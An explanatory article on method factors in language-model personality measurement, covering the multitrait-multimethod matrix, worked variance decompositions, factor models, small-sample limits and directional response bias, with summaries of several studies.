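# Method factors in language model trait data: social desirability, agreement bias and assistant-likeness

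## How traits are measured in language models, and what a method factor is

Researchers describe how a large language model tends to behave in terms of traits, a concept borrowed from psychology. A trait is a lasting tendency, such as agreeableness or caution. To measure traits, researchers give a model personality questionnaires or have other models grade what it writes. Psychologists have worried about trait scores for about a century, because some of the variation in them comes from how the trait was measured rather than from the trait itself. When several scores share variation of this kind, the shared variation is called a method factor.

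Suppose a model rates its agreement with the statement "I am considerate" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and answers 5. In a new conversation, it also answers 5 to "I keep my cool". A second model then reads some of the first model's replies to ordinary users and gives them high grades for both warmth and calm. Perhaps the first model really is considerate and calm. Or perhaps it answers 5 to most statements about itself, and the second model gives high grades to anything fluent and polite. We can't tell which explanation is right from these four scores for one model. We would need to analyze scores from many models statistically.

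### Where the numbers come from

A measurement channel is a way of obtaining a trait score. There are five main ones.

| Channel | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A questionnaire item about the model itself, with a response scale | The number or option the model picks |
| Judge rating | Text the model wrote, plus a statement or rubric, shown to another language model | A grade |
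| Human rating | The same material, shown to people | A grade |
| Observed behaviour | A task or an everyday request | A choice or a count, such as words per reply |
| Internal activations | The network's internal numbers while it processes text | A position along a direction that researchers have linked to the trait |

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used four of these together. For the self-report, each model was given each item in a fresh conversation and asked for a whole number from 1 to 5. This was repeated 30 times per item, and the answers were averaged to give the item score. For the other three, Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 everyday prompts, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. Three judge models rated the replies, but none rated models from its own provider. A panel of 151 people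 rated a subset of 300 replies, and software counted features such as words and disclaimers. The judge ratings, human ratings and software counts were therefore all based on the same set of replies, while the self-reports came from separate conversations.

A self-report does not require the model to write anything. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) took a model's answer to be the option to which it assigned the highest probability as the next piece of text.

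### Scale scores and keying

A questionnaire scale has several items for one trait, and the scale score is usually their average. Before averaging, the researcher recodes some answers so that a higher number always means more of the trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) illustrates this with Neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset, which is one of the "Big Five" personality dimensions along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item, meaning that agreeing raises the Neuroticism score, while "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreeing lowers it. On a five-point scale, the researcher recodes a reverse-keyed answer by subtracting it from 6.

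A model that answers 2 to the worry item and 5 to the cool item gets 2 and 1 after recoding, an average of 1.5, which is low Neuroticism. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 and 2, an average of 3, the middle of the scale. The same habit would produce a score of 4, which is fairly high Neuroticism, if all the items were forward-keyed, and a score of 2 if all were reverse-keyed. Keying depends on the trait the scale is named for, so "I keep my cool" would be forward-keyed on a scale of calmness.

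Behavioural tasks have keying too. If a task offers a safe and a risky gamble, the risky one should be labelled A in some problems and B in others. If it is always B, a model that tends to choose B regardless of content will appear risk-seeking.

### Reliability, and why a high value settles so little

Once researchers have scores for many models, they can check which scores are related. A correlation measures the relation between two scores on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive when models that are above average on one score tend to be above average on the other, negative when they tend to be below average on the other, and zero when there is no straight-line relation.

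Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. The usual index for a scale is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how many items there are and how strongly they correlate after recoding. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, alpha equals *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). A long scale can therefore have a high alpha even if its items correlate weakly. For example, twenty items with an average correlation of 0.2 have an alpha of 0.83, which many researchers would accept without further checks.

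Anything that shifts the answers to all the items in the same direction raises alpha, whether or not it is the trait being measured. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 scales and tasks with varying shares of reverse-keyed items. Alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 on those with few or no reverse-keyed items, but was near zero or negative on those with balanced keying, and as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. (Alpha is negative when the recoded items tend to correlate negatively with one another.) If the traits had produced the high alphas, balanced keying should have lowered alpha far less.

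### Convergent and discriminant validity

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. They treat every test as a "trait-method unit" because any score reflects both the content the tester wants to measure and features of the procedure.

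They set two demands. Different measurements of the same trait should agree, which is convergent validity. And measures of different traits should come apart, which is discriminant validity; a test can fail because it correlates too *highly* with a test of something else. Checking both takes at least two traits and two methods, laid out in what they named a multitrait-multimethod matrix. One of their examples came from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, whose traits were measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Two of the four traits they show are enough here, with reliabilities in brackets:

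| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, test | Honesty, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The two measures of courtesy correlate at 0.13 and the two measures of honesty at 0.12. The methods barely agree on either trait, and these correlations are no higher than the 0.14 between honesty measured by one method and courtesy measured by the other. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty, however, correlate at 0.74, almost as highly as the ratings' reliability allows. The test's unreliability explains some of the weak agreement between methods, but not the 0.74. Either courteous children really do tend to be honest, or classmates were mostly rating how much they liked each other.

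Alpha tests neither requirement, because researchers compute it from one scale in one channel, without a second method or a second trait. Contreras found alphas of at least 0.93 on all five scales of a questionnaire written for language models, yet the self-reports correlated at only 0.09 on average with human ratings of the same qualities.

Studies of language models do report convergent validity, but the strength of that evidence depends on which two methods agreed. Serapio-García and colleagues correlated each scale of a 300-item personality questionnaire with the matching scale of a 44-item one. For discriminant validity, they required these correlations to exceed those between non-matching scales by at least 0.40 on average. This does test whether the scales measure distinct traits. But both questionnaires are self-reports, so on Campbell and Fiske's definition, the agreement between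 them falls well towards the reliability end of the continuum between reliability and validity.

The problem also occurs outside personality testing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 standard tests of capability and safety. In some cases, tests that shared a design feature, such as the scoring format, correlated more strongly than tests of the same concept.

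### What factor analysis and component analysis extract

Two traits measured by two methods fit in a small table, but a table of 45 questionnaires is too large to read by eye, so researchers compress it. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a table with 50 rows, one per model, and 45 columns, each holding a summary score from one questionnaire.

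Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the columns with weighted sums of them. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from row to row, for a fixed overall size of the weights. The next varies most while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In this table the first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance. Since the researchers had scaled every column to the same variance, that one number per model carried as much variation as 21 of the 45 questionnaires. If the questionnaires had been unrelated, the first component would have accounted for roughly 8% by chance in a table of this size.

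Factor analysis models each column of scores as a combination of a few unobserved factors plus a remainder that belongs to that column alone. A column's loading on a factor is the strength of the link between them. According to *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), each item in a good personality test should load highly on the factor for its own trait and close to zero on the rest. PCA also gives loadings, and in practice the two methods often give similar results. Neither method shows what a factor or component means, so the researcher has to look at which columns load highly and guess what they have in common.

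That guess mixes up method factors and general factors. A general factor is one dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many scales, whatever its cause. A method factor is variation that scores share because of how they were obtained, and it may be broad or narrow. Halo, in which a rater's overall impression affects ratings of separate qualities, would be a method factor confined to one channel.

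Campbell and Fiske discuss a case in which trait and method could not be fully separated. People had answered questions about mechanical and electrical facts, some in words and some in pictures. Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variance was general, a little over 21% was due to the verbal or pictorial form, and a little over 11% was due to the mechanical or electrical content. The general part could have been real competence from time spent in workshops, or it could equally have come from what all the tests shared, such as the multiple-choice format or differences in how hard people tried. Campbell and Fiske called it "uninterpretable" without more varied methods and more independent traits. They added that whether something counts as trait or method depends on what the tester wants to measure, so a habit of agreeing can be either a nuisance or the object of study.

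In language models, the main candidates for method factors are directional response bias, socially desirable responding and assistant-likeness, though assistant-likeness could easily be a trait in its own right.

### What varies: models, personas or runs

In human studies, each row of the table is a person. With language models, the researcher has to decide what a row is. It can be a model, as in the table of 50 models, or one of several runs of the same model on the same prompt. It can also be a persona, which is a character that the researcher prompts a model to play. Serapio-García and colleagues collected 1,250 response profiles from each model by varying short biographies and the wording of the instructions.

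Repeated runs of the same model often vary too little to be useful. Sühr and colleagues could not factor-analyse questionnaires that models had filled in without a persona or a planted first answer, because the answers varied too little, even at higher settings of the randomness in the models' output. Researchers can also overstate their sample size by counting each run as a separate subject. Contreras had 15 runs of each of 25 models in each half of the data, or 375 rows, but weighted each row by 1/15 so that the sample counted as 25.

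How the variance divides depends heavily on the study's design. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had seven models play characters with low, moderate or high levels of attention-deficit symptoms and then fill in a symptom questionnaire. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports, the choice of model for 0.3%, the prompt format for 0.5%, and repeated runs and other residual variation for 6.8%. Because the characters were written to differ so much, the differences between models made up only a small share of the total. A study of default models would examine only those differences.

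A relation at one of these levels need not exist at another. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared self-reports with behaviour in 11 models, each under dozens of settings. In one task a model stated how firmly it intended to sort words without bias, and then sorted them. Within models, a firmer intention went with *more* stereotyped sorting (a standardised slope of −0.63, where consistency would give a positive one). Between models the slope was close to zero (−0.03). In a card game, models with higher average Neuroticism took clearly less risk, but within a model Neuroticism and risk-taking were almost unrelated. Factor analysis works from correlations, so a factor found across the personas of a single model may be missing across fifty different models.

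### A bias that every model shares creates no correlation

Suppose four models have the following true scores for considerateness and calm, in that order, and that agreeing with any item on either scale raises the score on that scale.

| Model | No bias | Every model adds 0.5 | Biases differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 3.5, 3.5 | 2.5, 2.5 (bias −0.5) |
| B | 3, 4 | 3.5, 4.5 | 3.5, 4.5 (bias +0.5) |
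| C | 4, 3 | 4.5, 3.5 | 4.5, 3.5 (bias +0.5) |
| D | 4, 4 | 4.5, 4.5 | 3.5, 3.5 (bias −0.5) |
| Average | 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 4 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When every model adds half a point to every answer, the averages rise by half a point and the correlation between the two unrelated traits stays at zero, because each model's distance from the average is unchanged. When the biases differ across models, the averages in this example stay the same but the correlation rises to 0.5. If the second scale is scored as Neuroticism instead of calm, the correlation becomes −0.5. In the model of responding that Meyer and colleagues use, the covariance between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers also depends on how much bias varies across language models, and a constant bias has no effect on it.

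The rule has an exception at the ends of the scale. If a common shift pushes many models' scores up to the maximum of 5, the differences between models shrink and the correlations can change. Otherwise, a finding that models on average describe themselves as kinder than people do is compatible with any amount of shared variation between models, including none.

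## How one shared factor hides missing distinctions and creates false agreement

A bias that varies across language models can make two unrelated traits correlate. Which correlations it changes depends on whether it affects one measurement channel or several.

### The four parts of a score

Take many language models and score each of them on several traits through several channels. Rescale every column of scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that each score is a weighted sum of four parts:

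score = √*t* × trait + √*s* × shared factor + √*c* × channel factor + √*e* × error

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure. The shared factor affects scores on every trait in every channel. Assistant-likeness is one candidate. A model that closely resembles a typical assistant might describe itself as kind and careful, and also write replies that a judge grades that way. The channel factor affects scores on every trait, but only in one channel, as a judge's halo effect would. Error is different for every score. If each part has a variance of 1 and the parts are uncorrelated, then *t*, *s*, *c* and *e* are shares of the score's variance and add up to 1.

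The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product across models. Multiplying out the two sums gives a term for each pair of parts, one from each score. Terms that pair two different parts average zero, because the parts are uncorrelated. A part that occurs in both scores contributes its share (√*t* × √*t* = *t*, for instance), so the correlation is the sum of the shares that the two scores have in common.

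The table gives a formula for each kind of cell in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The last column uses a trait share of 0.10, a shared factor of 0.40, a channel factor of 0.20 and error of 0.30.

| Pair of scores | Campbell and Fiske's name | Correlation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same channel, measured twice | monotrait-monomethod (reliability) | *t* + *s* + *c* | 0.70 |
| Same trait, different channels | monotrait-heteromethod (validity) | *t* + *s* | 0.50 |
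| Different traits, same channel | heterotrait-monomethod | *s* + *c* | 0.60 |
| Different traits, different channels | heterotrait-heteromethod | *s* | 0.40 |

The channel share *c* appears only where both scores come from the same channel. A channel factor makes traits look alike within that channel, but it can't make self-reports agree with judges. The shared factor *s* appears in every row, so it raises both the correlations between different traits and the apparent agreement between channels.

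The formulas assume that the shared factor raises all scores. If it raises agreeableness and lowers neuroticism, the two will correlate at −0.40 across channels instead of 0.40, which is why researchers often compare absolute values.

### Reading the 0.50 on its own

Here is the full example for two traits and two channels, with reliabilities in brackets:

| | Agreeableness, self-report | Caution, self-report | Agreeableness, judge | Caution, judge |
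|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, self-report | (0.70) | | | |
| Caution, self-report | 0.60 | (0.70) | | |
| Agreeableness, judge | 0.50 | 0.40 | (0.70) | |
| Caution, judge | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | (0.70) |

Suppose a researcher measures only agreeableness and finds the correlation of 0.50. The researcher would naturally conclude that models which call themselves agreeable also write more agreeable replies, and that two very different methods have confirmed each other. With 50 models, the correlation would be highly significant. The researcher might even divide it by 0.70 to correct for the unreliability of the two measures, and report 0.71.

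Four fifths of the agreement comes from the shared factor. Each agreeableness score correlates at only 0.32 (√0.10) with agreeableness itself, and at 0.63 with the shared factor. A model's self-reported *caution* correlates at 0.40 with the judge's agreeableness grade, almost as strongly as its self-reported agreeableness does. The researcher can't detect the shared factor without measuring a second trait.

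Very different mixtures give the same 0.50. In all three rows below, the channel factor is 0.20 and error is 0.30:

| Trait share | Shared factor | Same trait, different channels | Different traits, different channels | Different traits, same channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

In the top row the measures work well, and in the bottom row they contain nothing of the trait.

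Adding more channels does not help if the same factor affects them too. Suppose the researcher adds human ratings with the same shares as in the worked example and averages the three channels. The errors and channel factors partly cancel, but the shared factor does not. The shared factor makes up 60% of the variance of the average, up from 40%, while the trait makes up 15%. The three-channel averages for agreeableness and caution correlate at 0.70, even though the two traits are unrelated.

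### Taking the shared factor out

If the researcher could observe the shared factor and subtract it from every score, 0.60 of the original variance would remain, of which 0.10 is the trait. The same trait would then correlate at 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.17 across channels. Different traits would correlate at 0 across channels and at 0.33 within a channel, because of the channel factor. The researcher can also calculate the 0.17 directly from the matrix, where the same trait correlates at 0.50 across channels and different traits correlate at 0.40: (0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.17.

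Researchers rarely have a direct measure of the shared factor. A cruder method is centring, which subtracts each subject's average across traits from each of that subject's scores. With many traits, centring each channel removes both the shared factor and the channel factor, provided both factors affect all traits equally. In the worked example, agreement would fall from 0.50 to 0.25.

*EviDial* (2026), a study of depression assessment, includes yes-or-no judgements of whether nine symptoms could be assessed under five protocols. Judgements of the same symptom correlated at 0.74 on average across protocols, and judgements of different symptoms correlated at 0.31 within a protocol. After centring on each participant's mean, these correlations were 0.62 and −0.07. Centring itself lowers correlations between different symptoms, since scores that sum to zero can't all be high together. Most of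 the agreement across protocols remained, so a general tendency to count a participant's symptoms as assessable explains only a small part of it.

The same data show that agreement alone can be misleading. Among 277 participants in the Chinese-language part, the uncentred correlations were 0.84 for the same symptom and 0.51 for different symptoms. Among 283 in the English-language part, they were 0.55 and 0.05. The Chinese-language measurements agree more strongly, but the English-language ones separate the symptoms better, with a gap between the two correlations of 0.49 against 0.33. The two parts also differed in source, instrument and sample, so language may not be the cause.

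### Campbell and Fiske's criteria

Campbell and Fiske broke their two demands down into four requirements, the last three of which concern discriminant validity.

| Requirement | In the example | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The same trait correlates across methods, well above zero | 0.50 | Yes |
| That correlation exceeds those between different traits across methods | 0.50 against 0.40 | Yes |
| It also exceeds those between different traits within a method | 0.50 against 0.60 | No |
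| Traits relate to one another in the same pattern in every block | All pairs equal | Yes, but uninformatively |

The example fails one requirement, which is enough to warn a careful reader, but it fails because of the channel factor, not the shared factor. The correlation for the same trait across channels exceeds the correlation for different traits across channels whenever *t* is greater than zero, and exceeds the correlation for different traits within a channel whenever *t* is greater than *c*. Neither comparison depends on *s*. If the channel share falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and the difference goes to error, the correlations become 0.50 for the same trait across channels, 0.40 for different traits across channels and 0.45 for different traits within a channel. The matrix then meets every requirement, although the shared factor still supplies four fifths of the agreement.

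Requiring the pattern of correlations to repeat across blocks doesn't help either. Suppose the shared factor has weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on three traits in every channel. It contributes 0.48, 0.24 and 0.18 to the three correlations between them in every block, so the pattern repeats perfectly even if the traits contribute nothing.

Campbell and Fiske knew that overlapping methods raise all the correlations between them, including those for the same trait. They concluded that researchers can usually hope only for evidence of "relative validity", meaning variation specific to a trait beyond what the methods share. In the example, this is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, which equals the trait share. They measured method variance as the difference between correlations within and across methods. Here that is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, which equals the channel share and leaves out the shared factor.

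The traits themselves may also be related. Suppose there is no shared factor, each score is 50% trait and 20% channel factor, and agreeableness and caution truly correlate at 0.80. The same trait again correlates at 0.50 across channels. Different traits correlate at 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 across channels and at 0.60 within a channel. The matrix is the same as before, so we can't determine from the matrix alone whether the 0.40 comes from a shared method factor or from traits that really go together. The figure of 0.17 is right only if the shared factor is not part of the trait.

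Campbell and Fiske found the same ambiguity in a 1937 study of animal drives, which measured hunger and thirst with an obstruction box and an activity wheel. Across the two devices, hunger correlated with hunger at 0.48 and thirst with thirst at 0.33, while hunger on one device correlated with thirst on the other at 0.31 and 0.35. Within the activity wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87. The methods seemed about as independent as anyone could make them, but Campbell and Fiske noted that either overlapping methods or related drives could explain the generally high correlations between different drives across devices. Low correlations would also have been ambiguous, because a negative relation between traits can cancel a positive one between methods.

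### Bifactor models and method-factor models

Researchers can also estimate the parts directly with a bifactor model, in which every score depends on one general factor, one narrower factor shared with a group of other scores, and error. The general and narrow factors are uncorrelated. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted such a model to more than 4,000 language models' answers to benchmark questions, with one narrow factor for each benchmark. The correlation between two questions is then the product of their loadings on the general factor, plus the product of their loadings on the narrow factor if they come from the same benchmark.

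A bifactor model estimates how much variation is common to all the scores and how much is specific to each group. The meaning of the common part depends on which scores the researcher included. If they are all self-reports, every score contains both the shared factor and the self-report channel factor, and the statistical model can't separate the two. In the worked example, it would find a general factor that accounts for 60% of the variance, but a third of that would come from the self-report channel alone.

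Separating traits from methods requires scores from several channels, and each score needs a trait factor and a method factor. The most complete model lets the trait factors correlate with one another, and the method factors with one another. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, call this model a conceptual "gold standard" that fails in practice. Estimation often fails or gives impossible results, such as negative error variances, even on data simulated to fit the model.

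The worked example suggests one reason. The correlations fit perfectly if each score is 50% trait, the traits correlate at 0.80 and the method factors are unrelated. They fit equally well if each score is 10% trait and 60% method, the traits are unrelated and the two method factors correlate at 0.67. When the loadings are nearly equal, the data provide little basis for choosing between the two solutions.

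One alternative model has one fewer method factor than there are methods. The researcher picks a reference method, say self-report, and defines each trait factor as the reliable part of the self-reported trait. Each other method gets a factor for the part of its scores that self-reports can't predict. This makes estimation more stable and lets the researcher answer a clear question, such as how far judge ratings depart from self-reports.

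Agreement between two measures does not establish how much of either reflects the trait. In the worked example, self-reported agreeableness would predict 51% of the reliable variance in the judge's agreeableness ratings (0.71 squared), but the trait accounts for only 14%. The rest of the 51% comes from the shared factor, which is now inside the trait factor. The problem is visible in the correlation between the trait factors for agreeableness and caution, which is 0.86. Reports of this kind of model should therefore include the correlations among its trait factors.

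Marsh and colleagues recommend returning to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons after using several items per score to remove measurement error. In the example, this would raise the correlations from 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.71, 0.57 and 0.86. The gaps grow but the order stays the same, so the correction helps with unreliable scores but does not remove the shared factor.

### Why 25 to 56 language models are few

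Marsh and colleagues demonstrated their method on 18,047 students. Studies that compare traits across language models have far fewer subjects. Contreras used 25 models, and Meyer and colleagues used 56.

With 25 independent models, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75. With 56 models, the interval is about 0.27 to 0.67. In the worked example, the evidence for a trait is the difference between 0.50 and 0.40, which is far smaller than either interval. Contreras had the same problem when testing whether one common factor could explain the self-report, judge and human scores for the same trait. One correlation was 0.14 below the minimum a single factor allows, but the confidence interval ran from 0.36 below that minimum to 0.07 above it, so a single factor remained possible.

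With five traits and three channels, the full trait-and-method factor model has 58 quantities to estimate: 15 trait loadings, 15 method loadings, 15 error variances, 10 correlations between traits and 3 between methods. Working from individual items is harder still, because Contreras's 240 items have 28,680 pairwise correlations, all estimated from 25 models.

Both factor models fit the data poorly. The flexible one scored 0.65 and the strict one 0.53 on a common fit index, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. Contreras relied instead on finding the same five factors in two halves of the data. But the halves were different runs of the same 25 language models, so an accidental pattern among those models would appear in both. The match mainly shows that a model's answers are stable from run to run.

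Models from one developer also tend to resemble each other, so 25 models provide less information than 25 unrelated subjects would. Contreras tested whether this affected the factors by removing each developer's models in turn. The factors mostly stayed similar, but Verbosity, one of the five, depended largely on OpenAI's four models. Without them, its similarity to the original factor fell to 0.61, where 0.95 counts as equivalent.

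Larger collections can have the same problem. Many of the entries that Hardy and colleagues analysed are modified copies of a few base models, and they warn that treating these entries as independent overstates precision and biases the result towards the largest families. They also found that a more flexible factor model can fit better but predict worse. When they allowed the narrow factors of the bifactor model to correlate, a standard fit index improved slightly, but the model's accuracy at telling right from wrong answers, tested on answers held back from the fitting, fell from 0.95 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. If this happens with thousands of entries, a good fit to a few dozen is little reason to trust a model.

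### The case for good validity

*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (Serapio-García et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025; preprint 2023) provides the best-known evidence that personality scores can be valid in language models. In each of 18 models, the researchers checked whether the two questionnaires met their requirement of a 0.40 gap between same-trait and different-trait correlations.

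The last column of this table uses the formula that gave 0.17 in the worked example. The other figures are theirs, with different-trait correlations averaged as absolute values.

| Language model | Same trait | Different traits | Gap | Same trait, shared part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 | about 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 | about 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 | about 0.6 |
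| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.29 | about 0.6 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 | about 0.4 |
| PaLM 62B, without instruction training | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 | none |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o have similar convergence values, 0.84 and 0.90, but only GPT-4o passes the test of distinctness. Seven of the 18 models reached a gap of 0.40, although another table in the preprint shows two of those seven slightly below that threshold.

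These results are evidence against a single factor explaining everything. A factor that moved all traits equally could not produce a gap of 0.48. In the larger instruction-trained models, most of the agreement remains after the factor is removed, though it is still unclear what that agreement reflects.

Both questionnaires are self-reports, so they share the whole self-report channel factor, and they describe the same traits in similar words. In the worked example, two such questionnaires would agree at 0.70 instead of 0.50. The gap rule guards against a factor that affects all traits alike, but not against one specific to a single trait in a single channel. A model might consistently describe itself as talkative on both questionnaires without writing more than other models do. That consistency would widen the gap and look exactly like a trait. Serapio-García and colleagues also checked their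 scores against related qualities, such as aggression and creativity, but they measured those with questionnaires too.

The variation came from the prompts, which combined each of 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the response scale. Serapio-García and colleagues used each of the 1,250 combinations for both questionnaires so that they could pair the scores. One biography describes someone who is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family. A language model given this text before every item will tend to give introverted answers on both questionnaires, if it can follow the description. Differences in the wording of the response scale also affected both questionnaires.

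The correlations therefore measure how consistently one language model plays an assigned character. Serapio-García and colleagues analysed each model separately, so differences between models such as GPT-4o and Llama 2 could not affect the correlations.

The 1,250 combinations reuse the same 50 biographies, so they are not independent subjects. Serapio-García and colleagues gave this as one reason why conventional factor analysis was inappropriate, since the personas were repeated copies with changed instructions and had too little random individual variation. If the 50 biographies are treated as the sample, which is more cautious, GPT-4o's 0.90 has an interval of about 0.83 to 0.94, so its convergence is not in doubt.

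In an exploratory factor analysis run "with great caution", more than 72% of the items loaded on the expected trait for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B. For Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fewer than 45% did, even though its gap was exactly 0.40.

### Personas across more varied channels

In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used methods that differ more. Language models played personas, and each persona answered a questionnaire, chose between options in 30 situations and wrote free answers to 18 prompts. Fixed rules scored the choices, and a judge model graded the free answers. All three methods measured the same six narrow traits, such as respectfulness and emotional volatility.

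For 75 fictional characters and public figures, the average correlation between measurements of the same trait across channels was 0.73. These same-trait correlations were significantly above zero in 99% of tests. They exceeded correlations between different traits across channels in 79% of tests and within a channel in 71%, and they met all three conditions in 68%. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met all three in every test. Creative imagination had a moderate same-trait correlation across channels, but it exceeded the correlations with different traits within a channel in only 18% of tests. One collection of personas drawn from ordinary users' chats had a lower average same-trait correlation (0.69) but met all three conditions more often (75%), so stronger agreement did not go with better separation between traits.

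This is stronger evidence than two questionnaires can give, at least for some traits. As Zhang and colleagues argue, a response style that moved all six traits together would not produce such separation by itself. But a large shared factor combined with a modest trait effect can pass all these tests, as the example with a channel share of 0.05 did. Zhang and colleagues also accept that their checks can't rule out a bias from using the same language model throughout.

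They also compared the three channels with the public's votes on the same 75 figures' personalities, taken from a website. Self-reports correlated at 0.80 with the scenario choices and 0.71 with the graded answers, but at 0.62 with the votes. The scenario choices and graded answers correlated with the votes at 0.57 and 0.52. The channels may share something that the public does not see in these figures. The votes were also a rough match, because they covered five broad traits and the channels measured six narrow ones.

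Studies of personas often measure agreement within each persona, by correlating its trait scores in one channel with its trait scores in another. Zhang and colleagues obtained average correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 this way, depending on how they described the persona to the model. But a trait profile shared by all the personas raises these correlations, even though it adds nothing to correlations computed across personas.

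In one extreme case, *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 psychological scales, using features extracted by two methods. Across posts, the two versions of the same scale correlated at only 0.06 on average. Within a post, the two profiles of 26 scores correlated at 0.71. Harry and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in calibration, but adding a constant to a scale or stretching it doesn't change its correlation across posts. A likelier explanation is that both methods gave almost every post much the same profile, high on some scales and low on others, but disagreed about which posts scored higher.

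Zhang and colleagues tested whether a persona's behaviour matched its own self-report better than it matched those of the other 74. The persona's own self-report was the best match 15% of the time for scenario choices and 10% for free answers, against 1.3% by chance. So the channels pick up something about individual personas, but much less than profile correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 suggest. With only six traits, many personas have similar profiles, so even good measures would often pick the wrong self-report.

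## Directional response bias: answering by position on the scale

Directional response bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, whatever the item says. It is one candidate for the shared factor, and researchers can estimate it from the answers themselves. A trait moves the raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while a directional bias moves them in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues used this difference to estimate how much of the variation among 56 language models comes from the trait and how much from the bias.

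### Separating the trait from the bias

They treat each raw answer as a sum:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Each respondent has one value for the trait and one for the bias, while the noise differs from answer to answer. On a scale from 1 to 5 the midpoint is 3. Over many items the noise averages out, so a respondent's mean answer is trait + bias on forward-keyed items and 6 − trait + bias on reverse-keyed items. Half the difference between these means gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

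trait = 3 + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − 3

Suppose a model's raw answers average 4.0 on items such as "I worry about things" and 3.4 on items such as "I keep my cool". Its estimated Neuroticism is 3.3, slightly above the scale's midpoint, and its bias is +0.7. The forward-keyed items alone would give a Neuroticism estimate of 4.0, and the recoded reverse-keyed items alone would give 2.6.

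The two means also show whether traits or biases vary more across respondents. If trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance of the forward and reverse means is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Each mean has a variance equal to the sum of the two. Dividing the covariance by that sum gives the correlation between the means, and rearranging gives the bias's share of the variation:

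bias share = (1 + correlation) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and +1 means that they differ only in bias. At zero, the trait and bias each account for half of the differences between respondents. Leftover noise pulls the correlation towards zero and each estimated share towards one half, but the effect is negligible with at least 24 items of each keying per trait, as in the main questionnaire here.

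### What 56 models answered

The panel had 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. All had received instruction training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model answered each item in a new conversation at temperature zero, so it always gave its most probable answer.

Meyer and colleagues chose two batteries that large samples of people had already taken. One was a 300-item personality questionnaire on which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, with answers from 20,993 people. The other contained 24 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires and choices between gambles, with answers from 1,507 people. The five personality scales and the 24 risk-taking measures make 29 instruments in total.

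These are the correlations between forward and reverse means on the personality questionnaire:

| Trait | 56 models | 51 models, without constant responders | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | 0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.69 |
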